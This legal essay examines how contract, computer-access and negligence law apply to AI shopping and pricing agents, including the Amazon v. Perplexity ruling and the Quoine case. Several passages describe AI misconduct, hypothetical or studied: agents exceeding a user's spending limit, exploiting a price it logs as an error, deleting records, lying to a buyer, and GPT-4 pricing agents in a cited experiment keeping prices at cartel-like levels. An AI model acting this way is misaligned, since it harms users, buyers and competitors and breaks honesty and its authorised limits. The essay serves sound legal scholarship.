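Under US statutes from around 2000, a person whose software agent buys seats for her almost certainly has to pay for them. The law is much less clear about whether she is bound by the small print or by purchases she told the agent not to make, and whether an agent can give consent on her behalf when the purpose of that consent is to make sure she is informed.

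### How courts find agreement on a web page

Because a court can't know what a customer was thinking, it asks whether the page gave a reasonable user conspicuous notice of the terms, and whether the user then did something that showed assent. The law firm Proskauer describes a spectrum. At one end is *clickwrap*, where the user accepts terms by clicking a button or ticking a box next to them, and which courts often enforce. At the other end is *browsewrap*, where the terms are behind a link and the site treats anyone who uses it as having accepted them. Courts enforce it much less readily. In between are pages with a notice near the "Purchase" button saying that pressing it also means agreeing to the linked terms.

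*Tejon v. Zeus Networks* (2026) concerned a page of this middle kind. A customer who had subscribed to a video service sued it over privacy, and the company sought private arbitration, as its terms required. The subscription page had two large red buttons for the annual and monthly plans, with small gray text below them linking to the terms. A divided federal appeals court held that the terms did not bind the customer, because the link was among the least visible text on the page and was surrounded by clutter about age limits and renewals.

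Another appeals court enforced an arbitration clause the same year, in *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, though it called the question close. The notice was directly below the button, the link was in contrasting blue, and people who ask for mortgage offers can expect terms to apply.

These factors all concern human sight and attention. A red button does not distract software that reads a page's text directly, and gray letters are as legible to it as blue ones. On the page in *Tejon*, an agent would probably have found the notice and could have opened the link. A court might therefore decide that the notice was good enough for the agent that read it. People who send agents would then be bound by terms that people who click for themselves can escape.

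The alternative is to keep asking what a reasonable person would have noticed, even though no person saw the page. Rida (2025) takes this approach in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, an essay on European law, and argues that the law should not demand more expertise from consumers just because software assists them. This approach also seems fairer, because the seller designed one page for everybody and shouldn't be treated more leniently for a bad design just because an agent opened it.

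### The statutes that dropped the human step

According to Proskauer, every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. An AI agent that buys tickets while its user is at work easily fits the meaning of "electronic agent" in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

Section 14 of UETA most directly removes the need for human involvement. The Maine Legislature's enacted version, *Automated transaction*, allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Section 9 addresses whose contract it is by making an electronic record or signature "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person". The official comments explain that a person's acts include those of the person's tools, such as a computer that a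 business has programmed to order goods when its stock reaches a certain level.

Under the E-SIGN clause, 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h) (U.S. Code, *General rule of validity*, 2010), a contract cannot be denied legal effect "solely because" electronic agents were involved, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines whether the action is attributable to that person.

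According to UETA's official comments, when no person is present, the intention to contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine". In 1999, the same business usually programmed and used the machine. A manufacturer chose the stock level at which its computer would reorder, so the order carried out the manufacturer's earlier decision. With an AI agent, a developer trains the model and the ticket buyer types one sentence. Proskauer points out that their intentions can differ, for example if the developer has built the tool to favour a particular shop. The drafters did foresee programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

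Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. So even if the agent has validly bought two seats, a court would still have to decide whether the purchase included the arbitration clause.

### Who bears the risk of a surprise?

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model commercial laws, which have no force in a country until its legislature adopts them. UNCITRAL (2024) addressed attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can avoid attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

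In a guide to the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not know what the system is doing at each step. Attribution only connects the act to a person instead of the machine, and other law determines what that person owes. The drafters considered adding a rule on how to establish what a user intended or knew, but left the question to judges because contract laws differ so much on it.

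Article 8 softens the rule, but it is optional. It stops the other party from relying on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected the act and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Many drafters thought existing law could already deal with surprises and worried that a special rule would interfere with that law.

Suppose the ticket buyer tells her agent to pay under £80 a seat and it pays £250. She may meet the first condition but not the second, because the seller received an ordinary order at its advertised price. If the agent had ordered 400 seats for one household, the seller should have suspected a mistake. Article 8 would therefore protect people from a bad deal only when it is so strange that the other party should suspect something is wrong.

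### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The best-known case about an absurd deal between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with software that set its own prices. B2C2's programmer had set the software to offer ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each if it found too few orders to work out a market price.

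In April 2017, one ether traded for about 0.04 bitcoin. One day that month, a fault at the exchange Quoine left it with hardly any orders, and B2C2's software switched to its fallback price. Quoine's system was automatically buying ether to close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought from B2C2 at about 10 bitcoin per ether, 250 times the market rate. No person on either side reviewed the trades before they went through. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

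Quoine relied on *unilateral mistake*, a doctrine that can undo a contract if one side was fundamentally mistaken and the other side knew it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the customers testified that they had believed the exchange had safeguards against trades at such prices, and the trial court accepted this. The court then had to decide whether B2C2 knew of their mistake. Software has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the court considered what the programmer knew.

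The appeal court kept that approach. Under the test described in WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the programmer must have known, or be treated as having known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and must have acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered the programmer's state of mind only at the time of programming, but the appeal court considered it up to the time of the contract. B2C2's programmer had chosen the 10 bitcoin price to protect the company when data ran out, not to exploit another party's mistake. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the court held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

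Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the case, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices, and any trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits software like B2C2's because the programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and a particular person had typed in the number 10. The test works badly for an AI agent. Suppose an airline lists a £4,000 seat at £40 by mistake, and a traveller's agent finds it, notes in its log that the price is probably an error, and buys the seat. The engineers who trained the model know nothing about the flight, and the traveller, who asked for a cheap fare, knows nothing about the listing. A court that looks only for a person who knew about the error will find nobody, so the traveller can keep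 a bargain that he could have lost if he had seen the price himself.

Mance's question works better because it doesn't depend on finding the right mind. But traders use automated systems partly because they want completed deals to stay completed, and that becomes less certain if a judge may later decide that a deal looked absurd. This uncertainty seems acceptable when the price is 250 times the market rate, but it would be a real problem at twice the market rate.

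### When the agent exceeds its instructions

Proskauer gives examples of how an agent could err without anybody cheating. A user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. Another wants running shoes for under $100 and gets a £250 pair from Britain. The firm reads UETA as making users responsible by default, because they set the tool to work. Users could try to recover the money from the developer, but the terms of early agent products disclaimed responsibility for the agents' actions and even required users to cover claims arising from the products' use.

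European law may give a different answer. Rida treats the agent's power to buy as a *mandate*, the civil-law term for authority to act for someone else. An act beyond the mandate generally doesn't bind the principal, so the shop could not enforce the sale of the £250 shoes. The exception is *apparent authority*, where the shop had good reason to believe the agent was allowed to do what it did. This exception could cover many online purchases that exceed the mandate, because a shop that receives a complete order and a working card sees no sign of a spending limit.

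Who bears the loss depends largely on whether the law treats the software as a tool or as something like a representative. A person who uses a tool badly bears the loss, but may not have to when a representative disobeys them.

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform, chose the word "tool" but softened the consequences. The institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced 25 articles on AI systems that help consumers make contracts. Like UNCITRAL's text, they are models for legislators. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The summary mentions no requirement that the seller knew of the departure. If there is none, the woman with the £250 seats could avoid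 a contract that would bind her under UNCITRAL's Article 8.

Someone has to bear that loss. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the webinar whether the rules were fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also thought some of the liability rules might be too heavy for the companies that supply the assistants. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission likewise warned that rigid obligations could discourage innovation. Tang's point about traders is strong for concert tickets, because a seat returned after the concert is worthless and the seller did nothing wrong. Making the assistant's supplier pay would spare the seller that loss, and the supplier is also best able to make the assistant respect a limit of £80.

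Article 6 of the institute's rules is also meant to prevent such disputes. Suppliers must either let consumers confirm or object to each contract, or let them opt out entirely. Confirmation works only if people look at what they are confirming, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. An £80 limit that someone set in advance probably reflects what they want better than their fiftieth confirmation of the day.

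Businesses can settle this question in their contract if they can agree on what counts as an "unexpected outcome". *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the institute has not adopted, offers three definitions. An unexpected outcome can be an act outside the limits in the contract, an act the parties could not reasonably expect, or an act that departs from the settings the user chose. The last definition favours the user most and is the riskiest for the other party, which may have no way of seeing those settings.

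One of the draft's options frees the user from an unexpected outcome only if they give prompt notice. That is reasonable between companies, but it again assumes that a human is present, since somebody must read the agent's orders soon enough to object.

### A right to undo mistakes, for people only

UETA protects people who make mistakes when they deal with machines. Suppose a man orders 100 widgets from a website but types 1,000. Section 10, enacted in Maine as *Effect of change or error*, lets him escape the order if the site gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error. He must promptly tell the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The parties cannot agree to remove this right. The drafters created it because a machine may ship the goods before anyone can correct the order.

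If the man's AI agent orders 1,000 widgets instead, the man himself has made no error in dealing with the website. The section protects individuals from their own mistakes, and the official comments leave an electronic agent's errors to any checking procedure the parties agreed on and to the general law of mistake. That law is usually harder to invoke, because the seller often has no reason to suspect a mistake. A court could stretch the section to treat the agent's error as the man's own, but the wording gives little support for that.

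Even a generous reading might not help him, because Section 10 encourages sellers to add a confirmation screen, and doing so generally defeats the right. A person who sees "1,000 widgets" on that screen has a good chance of noticing the extra zero, but an agent that misinterpreted the instruction as 1,000 will probably confirm the order because the quantity matches. He may still be able to dispute the card payment, but that depends on payment rules rather than on UETA.

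### Is assent becoming a fiction?

One view is that attribution settles nearly every practical question. If someone tells an agent to buy a product and it does, Proskauer expects the legal analysis of most purchases to end with the electronic-contract statutes. A later dispute about damaged goods or a declined card has nothing to do with the agent. The rule is also reasonably fair, because the user chose the agent, instructed it and benefits from the purchase, while the seller can't inspect or control the agent. Rida reaches a similar conclusion from European law, under which a person always consents and the software only expresses that person's will.

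The opposing view is that this describes a will that nobody had. The ticket buyer wanted two decent seats, but the law treats her as having agreed to forty clauses about refunds, arbitration and resale. UNCITRAL acknowledges that advances in AI have renewed the debate over whether the output of an unpredictable system can properly express its user's will.

Assent to small print was already a fiction when Lord Denning wrote about car-park tickets, as supporters of attribution can point out. But a seller who hid its terms could still lose in court, as the video service did in *Tejon*, so sellers had some reason to make them visible. If everything an agent's software can technically read binds its user, that reason disappears for every customer who sends an agent.

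Agents could also make a user's assent better informed. An agent could read all forty clauses in seconds and tell its user that the seller refuses refunds, which most people would not find out for themselves. Whether it does so depends on the developer, and a warning is of limited use if only one company sells the tickets.

Attributing the agent's acceptance to the ticket buyer seems convincing for the seats and the price, because her instruction was real consent to a range of purchases and the agent picked one of them. The case for attribution is weaker for an unusual clause she never considered, and weaker still if the agent broke her limit. Following Lord Justice Megaw's approach in *Thornton*, a court could hold her to the purchase and still ask whether the seller had done enough to bring a harsh clause to a person's attention, perhaps by requiring agents to pass it on.

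### Consent that has to inform somebody

Some rules require more than a valid contract. They make a business give a person information, or ask their permission, because the person is supposed to think about it.

E-SIGN has a rule of this kind for information that another law requires a company to give consumers in writing. The company may send it electronically only if the consumer has agreed. Under subsection (c) of the U.S. Code section, the company must first explain the consumer's right to receive paper copies and to withdraw consent. The consumer must then consent in a way that "reasonably demonstrates that the consumer can access information" in the electronic form the company will use. If an agent opens a test document and clicks to consent, the company learns that the agent can open it, but the consumer may be unable to open the document or may not know that it exists.

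Under the same subsection, a contract is not invalid solely because the company failed to obtain this electronic consent. The consumer may still owe the money, though the company may have breached its separate duty to provide the information in writing.

European consumer law also requires sellers to give buyers certain information before a contract is made. The European Law Institute's interim report *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* takes the position that these duties still apply when a consumer uses an assistant. But as Christoph Busch warned, a disclosure has little effect if the buyer never weighs it. Sending the information to the agent in a form it can compare across shops may do more good, particularly for facts such as delivery costs. It would help less with a warning about the risks of a loan, which is meant to prompt a reaction from the borrower.

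Data protection is harder, because the consent has to be the person's own. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Websites often use a banner to ask for permission to track visitors, and an agent sent to buy a coat may click "accept all" because that is the quickest way to dismiss it. Its user has expressed no wish about tracking, and an instruction to buy a coat is not specific or informed consent to it.

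If the user has told the agent to refuse all optional tracking, the agent can do so, since the regulation sets no conditions for refusal. This may reflect what the user wants better than the clicks of an irritated person trying to get to the page. A standing instruction to accept is much harder to defend, because it would have to cover companies and uses of data that the user had not heard of when giving it. A developer who wants to avoid legal risk can have the agent refuse by default and ask the user only when a site won't work without permission.

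## Who is using a website when an agent browses it?

Even when a shopper gives her agent clear instructions, a shop may refuse to serve it. Amazon doesn't want other companies' AI agents in its store, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over its agent. The case raised the question of who is using the website when a shopper tells an agent to buy something, the shopper or the company that built the agent. This question hardly mattered when people did their own clicking.

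In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, concluded that when an agent works through a browser on a shopper's own computer, the shopper is the one using the website. No court has decided whether the same is true when the agent runs on its developer's computers.

### How Comet shops

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet. In the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) compares Comet to Google Chrome because it runs on the user's machine and fetches pages in the ordinary way. Comet also has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

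This can look to Amazon like a customer browsing. A browser normally sends each website a line of text, the *user-agent string*, that names the browser. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use this string to show when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity chose not to, and Smith considers that choice central to the dispute.

Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity restored the Assistant's access with an update within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string. In a letter for Amazon dated October 31, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Moez Kaba complained that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued within days. Insurance Journal (2025) reported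 that Amazon argued a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful, while Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying".

### A law against hacking

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1984 to stop people from breaking into computers. The law originally protected government-operated computers and those that held financial data or national security information. Since 1996 it has covered any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes practically every commercial website. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue.

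Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorization or beyond the authorization it had, and obtained information as a result. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and it counted the hours its employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet toward that amount. It made a similar claim under a California statute.

On March 9, 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. Although she had called the decision close, she found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*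 (2026). On August 4, the appeals court threw the order out.

### Whose tool is the Assistant?

Smith's reasoning starts with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person in the legal sense, which includes companies. The Assistant is a tool, "however advanced", so it cannot be the one accessing Amazon.

That left the possibility that Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon. The Supreme Court has held that accessing a computer means entering the system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Smith concluded that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not in itself entering Amazon's servers, and that it is the user who enters them, with the Assistant's help.

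Smith also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, the customers who asked it to shop might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose them to criminal liability.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, summarizes the ruling this way: an AI agent is a tool and not a legal person, so the user is the one accessing the site. But the agent's lack of legal personhood rules out only the Assistant. Perplexity is a company, so the statute can apply to it, and calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. The shopper sets the goal, and Perplexity's servers help choose the clicks. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes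 the reasoning as based on the meaning of "whoever", but adds that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

The user's request probably matters at least as much as the route the data take. The lack of a direct connection can't settle the question by itself either, because a thief who breaks into a bank's systems through a stranger's infected laptop has plainly accessed the bank, even though his own computer never connected to it. Unlike the laptop's owner, Comet's users installed the browser and asked it to shop.

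### Why Facebook won

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. Power Ventures continued, and the court held it liable under the CFAA because permission from Facebook's users was not enough once Facebook itself had refused.

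The case closely resembles Power Ventures. Like Power Ventures, Perplexity had its users' permission and continued after receiving a letter. Smith answered that the earlier judges had spent nearly all their analysis on authorization and had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. The opinion says the two cases differ "in several respects" but explains only this difference.

Perplexity's own precedent was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial court found no CFAA liability for a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to users. Smith thought this was an imperfect match too, because the Assistant appears to do more than passively collect data.

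*Power Ventures* is still good law, so it matters a lot who counts as accessing the site. If the developer does, a site owner can probably make further visits unlawful by sending the developer a letter, but that letter may achieve very little under the CFAA if the user is the one accessing the site.

### What Amazon can still do

Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in this statute, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before the court. On other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon's servers. The opinion leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass or negligence. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, so the lawsuit continues.

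A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms bind customers, and Amazon could close the accounts of those who send agents, but it would be an odd business strategy to sue them. (Whether an agent can accept such terms for its user is a separate problem.)

In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that may help Amazon against Perplexity itself. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab seats for Hannah Montana concerts. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG kept helping by relaying their requests. Ticketmaster beat RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether Amazon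 should win against Perplexity on other grounds.

In August, Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon now relies on contract law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that facts about Perplexity's own servers contradict. The August ruling covers only the evidence the judges had, so these new facts could matter a lot if Amazon can prove them.

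### The shopper's choice and the shop's refusal

The best argument for Perplexity is that the shopper may lawfully do everything the Assistant does. She has an account and may look at the products and buy them. Perplexity compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Perplexity says an agent inherits its user's permissions. If a site owner's objection could make this help a federal crime, people would have to check each website's policy before using ordinary software. Smith cites earlier rulings that warn against criminalising everyday activity merely because it involves a computer.

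Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It sells its own AI agents, and it earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). A customer who sends an agent sees fewer of its ads.

The site owner's strongest argument is about security. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against them. A fault in one widely used agent could affect thousands of accounts on the same day, and Amazon would have to deal with the disputed orders. Wikimedia's trouble tracing requests from OpenAI's agents supports this argument.

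Amazon's evidence against Comet was much weaker than its general argument. It submitted statements that the Assistant "may not select the best price", which would mostly harm the customer rather than Amazon. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. According to Perplexity, the expert also admitted that he could not fully reproduce the risks. Smith found that the potential harms did not justify an injunction.

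Goldman thinks both sides are partly right. Operators need the power to refuse visitors so they can fend off attacks, but they will also claim more of it than they need.

### Does an agent have to identify itself?

The appeals court did not decide this question, even though the companies had been fighting over it. Under the ruling, Perplexity's silence probably was not hacking. The ruling does not give agents a right to pass as people, and Amazon can still require disclosure in its terms.

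Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, quoted by Constantin, said that applications which buy on customers' behalf should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. The demand for openness is easier to defend than the demand to accept refusal. A shop that knows an agent is visiting can, without turning it away, ask for extra confirmation of a large order, leave the visit out of its advertising counts, or trace a fault to the right developer.

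In practice the two demands are linked, because Amazon uses identification to block agents. A developer that labels its agent honestly loses access to the store, which it might have kept by not identifying the agent. Perplexity therefore had an obvious reason not to identify its agent, and other developers will have the same reason until some sites admit agents that identify themselves. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and separately limit a large shop's freedom to refuse them. But the software's maker chooses what its user-agent string says, so such a rule would need a more reliable way to identify agents.

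### An agent on its developer's computers

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can shop and do other tasks for its user. Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that this machine is in Meta's cloud. So when Muse visits Amazon, the requests come from Meta's computers.

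Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20. Customers saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had agreed to. Amazon also says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent cannot see passwords because it uses them from secure storage. Both claims about passwords could be true, since Meta can store a password without its AI model reading it.

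Courts have not settled whether Meta or its user accesses Amazon. The argument that Meta does is stronger than the same argument about Perplexity, because Meta runs the browser and its computers contact Amazon's directly. Muse is also meant to act proactively, so it may do things its user did not specifically request. If a court agreed that Meta accesses Amazon, the case would look much like *Power Ventures*, and Amazon's refusal would probably make that access unauthorized.

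Meta could reply that the user still gives the order. Someone who rents a remote computer and uses it to open a website is normally the visitor, whoever owns the machine. Goldman mentions a copyright case about Cablevision's remote video recording service, in which the court held that the customers who pressed the button made the copies, although the company provided the system. The legal question under the CFAA is different, but the same reasoning would favor Meta. Smith's worry about turning customers into accomplices applies as much to Muse's users as to Comet's.

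A court might look at how specific the instruction was. A user who tells Muse to buy a particular coat from Amazon is much like a Comet user. It is harder to say that the user is visiting the site if Muse searches Amazon overnight, on its own initiative, for things she might like. Goldman expects courts to examine what developers do for their users, and warns that the point at which a developer becomes responsible is "undefined and currently invisible".

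If legality depended on where the browser runs, an agent's access to a website could be lawful when it buys a coat through a browser on the customer's laptop and unlawful when it buys the same coat through one in Meta's cloud. Developers would then have a reason to move their agents onto customers' devices, where Amazon would find them harder to tell from the customers.

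## Who is at fault when no person did the harmful act?

The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool when deciding who had visited a website, but it did not decide who must pay for damage a tool causes. An AI agent may delete a company's customer records while its user is asleep, and its developer may never have heard of the company.

Negligence law can often assign fault even when no person did the harmful act, because people can be careless long before the harm happens, for example by skipping a test. Rules that require someone to have intended the harm or agreed to it, such as those against fraud and price-fixing, are much harder to apply.

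### A barge with nobody aboard

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim usually has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. According to Lawfare, a jury usually decides what was reasonable, though breaking a safety statute, such as a traffic law, can be enough to prove carelessness.

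The American judge Hand (1947) gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York Harbor misjudged some mooring lines, and six barges broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody else was aboard to notice the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour.

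Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the loss if it did (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*, meaning that the precautions cost less than the loss they would be expected to prevent. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He did not require an attendant aboard at all times, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", but he held that it was fair to require one during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor where tugs were constantly moving barges in and out.

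The owner was therefore at fault because a person was missing, although nobody on the *Anna C* had done anything harmful. Hand also considered which losses the attendant's absence had caused. The tug's crew would have ignored the attendant's protests about the mooring lines, so his absence did not cause the collision. But he would have called for help once the barge was leaking, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. A court could apply the same test to a company that leaves an AI agent running unattended. If a person watching would have approved the harmful step anyway, as most of Anthropic's testers did, the company's failure to have someone watch did not cause the harm.

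### Fault before the event

Suppose a company is about to give an AI agent access to its customers' records. There is a 2% chance that the agent will destroy the records, which would cost the customers $1 million, and a $10,000 test would cut that chance to 0.5%. The test would reduce the expected loss from $20,000 to $5,000. That $15,000 reduction is more than the test costs, so under Hand's formula a company that skips it is negligent. If the possible loss were below about $667,000, the test would cost more than it saved and the company could reasonably skip it.

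A court can reach this result by examining people's decision to deploy the agent untested, which they probably discussed in emails. It doesn't have to ask why the agent deleted the records. The same reasoning applies to a decision to build the agent on an unsuitable model, to give it more access than its task required, or to leave it running after a warning.

Under the formula, a developer may have to do more to prevent harm than the companies that use its product. For example, the developer might sell this agent to 1,000 companies and be able to cut the risk at each from 0.5% to 0.4% with a further test costing $100,000. That reduction is worth only $1,000 to the customers of any one company, so no single company has to pay for the test. Across all 1,000 companies the reduction is worth $1 million, so a developer that skips the test is careless.

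A victim can still lose on causation, because courts generally require proof that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The $10,000 test meets that standard because it removes three quarters of the risk. A different test might cost $5,000 and cut the risk from 2% to 1.2%. Skipping it is careless, because it would have prevented $8,000 of expected loss. But there is only a 40% chance that it would have prevented any particular accident, so a company could skip tests like this for years and win every case.

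Even if a careful company runs the $10,000 test, the agent still has a 0.5% chance of destroying the records. If that happens, nobody may be at fault and the customers may bear the loss. Real estimates are also much less certain than these. Barge owners had generations of experience with storms, while a company with a new kind of agent may not know whether the risk is 2% or 0.02%.

### Rules that need a guilty mind

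Fraud generally requires that someone made a false statement, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant another person to rely on it. Suppose a man asks an AI agent to sell his car for a good price, and the agent tells a buyer that the car has never been in an accident. The car has been in one, but the man never told the agent about it and never saw the message. He did not lie, and the agent is not a person who can commit fraud. The buyer may have a claim for negligence or breach of contract, but will find it hard to prove fraud, which can carry heavier damages and a prison sentence.

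Most serious crimes have a similar requirement, which lawyers call *mens rea*, the guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks four levels of it: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Recklessness, or consciously ignoring a serious risk, is the most useful level for cases about agents. If the man knows that his agent often lies to buyers and uses it anyway, a prosecutor could call him reckless. But recklessness is not enough for a crime that requires purpose or knowledge, and because it depends on what the seller knew, it gives sellers a reason not to read their agents' messages.

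Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US price-fixing statute, forbids competitors to agree on prices, but a seller who only watches a rival's prices and matches them does not break it. Competitors who agree on prices still break it if they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters sold on Amazon. He and other sellers had agreed on the prices and used pricing software to set them.

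In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested how AI agents set prices without an agreement between sellers. They simulated a market with two rival sellers, each using a pricing agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4. In every round, each agent received a record of past prices and results and set a new price. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. They did not tell the agents to cooperate, and the agents could not message each other.

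The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The size of the markup depended on small differences in the wording of their instructions, none of which mentioned collusion. The agents' written plans mentioned the danger of a price war, and further tests suggested that this concern helped keep prices high. The experiment shows that agents can produce the effect of a cartel when nobody has agreed to anything. It does not show how much real shoppers overpay, because a market with two sellers and no newcomers is about the easiest place to keep prices high.

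Two gas stations on the same road can also keep prices high without talking to each other, and the law has long tolerated it. The risk seemed limited because people who want to keep prices high among many sellers usually have to talk to one another, which leaves witnesses and emails. That reasoning assumes people set the prices, and it weakens if pricing agents can keep them high without communicating. Hand's formula, a test for carelessness, doesn't help either, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act punishes agreement. A manager who reads in an agent's plan that it is avoiding a price war, and leaves it running, still hasn't agreed on anything with a competitor.

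### Can the law supply the missing intention?

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts can assign fault without finding that an AI program had intentions. Courts would presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold its designers and users to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Their guiding principle is that nobody should owe a lesser duty because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

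They defend this by arguing that the law looks for real intentions in order to protect human freedom, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making threats online had some awareness of how his words would come across, because people who fear punishment for innocent remarks will keep quiet.

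Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American politician who sues over a false story must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That test makes no sense for a language model that invents a criminal record. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a possibly defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps, such as testing it and filtering its output. People who publish what a model wrote would have to take reasonable care to check it.

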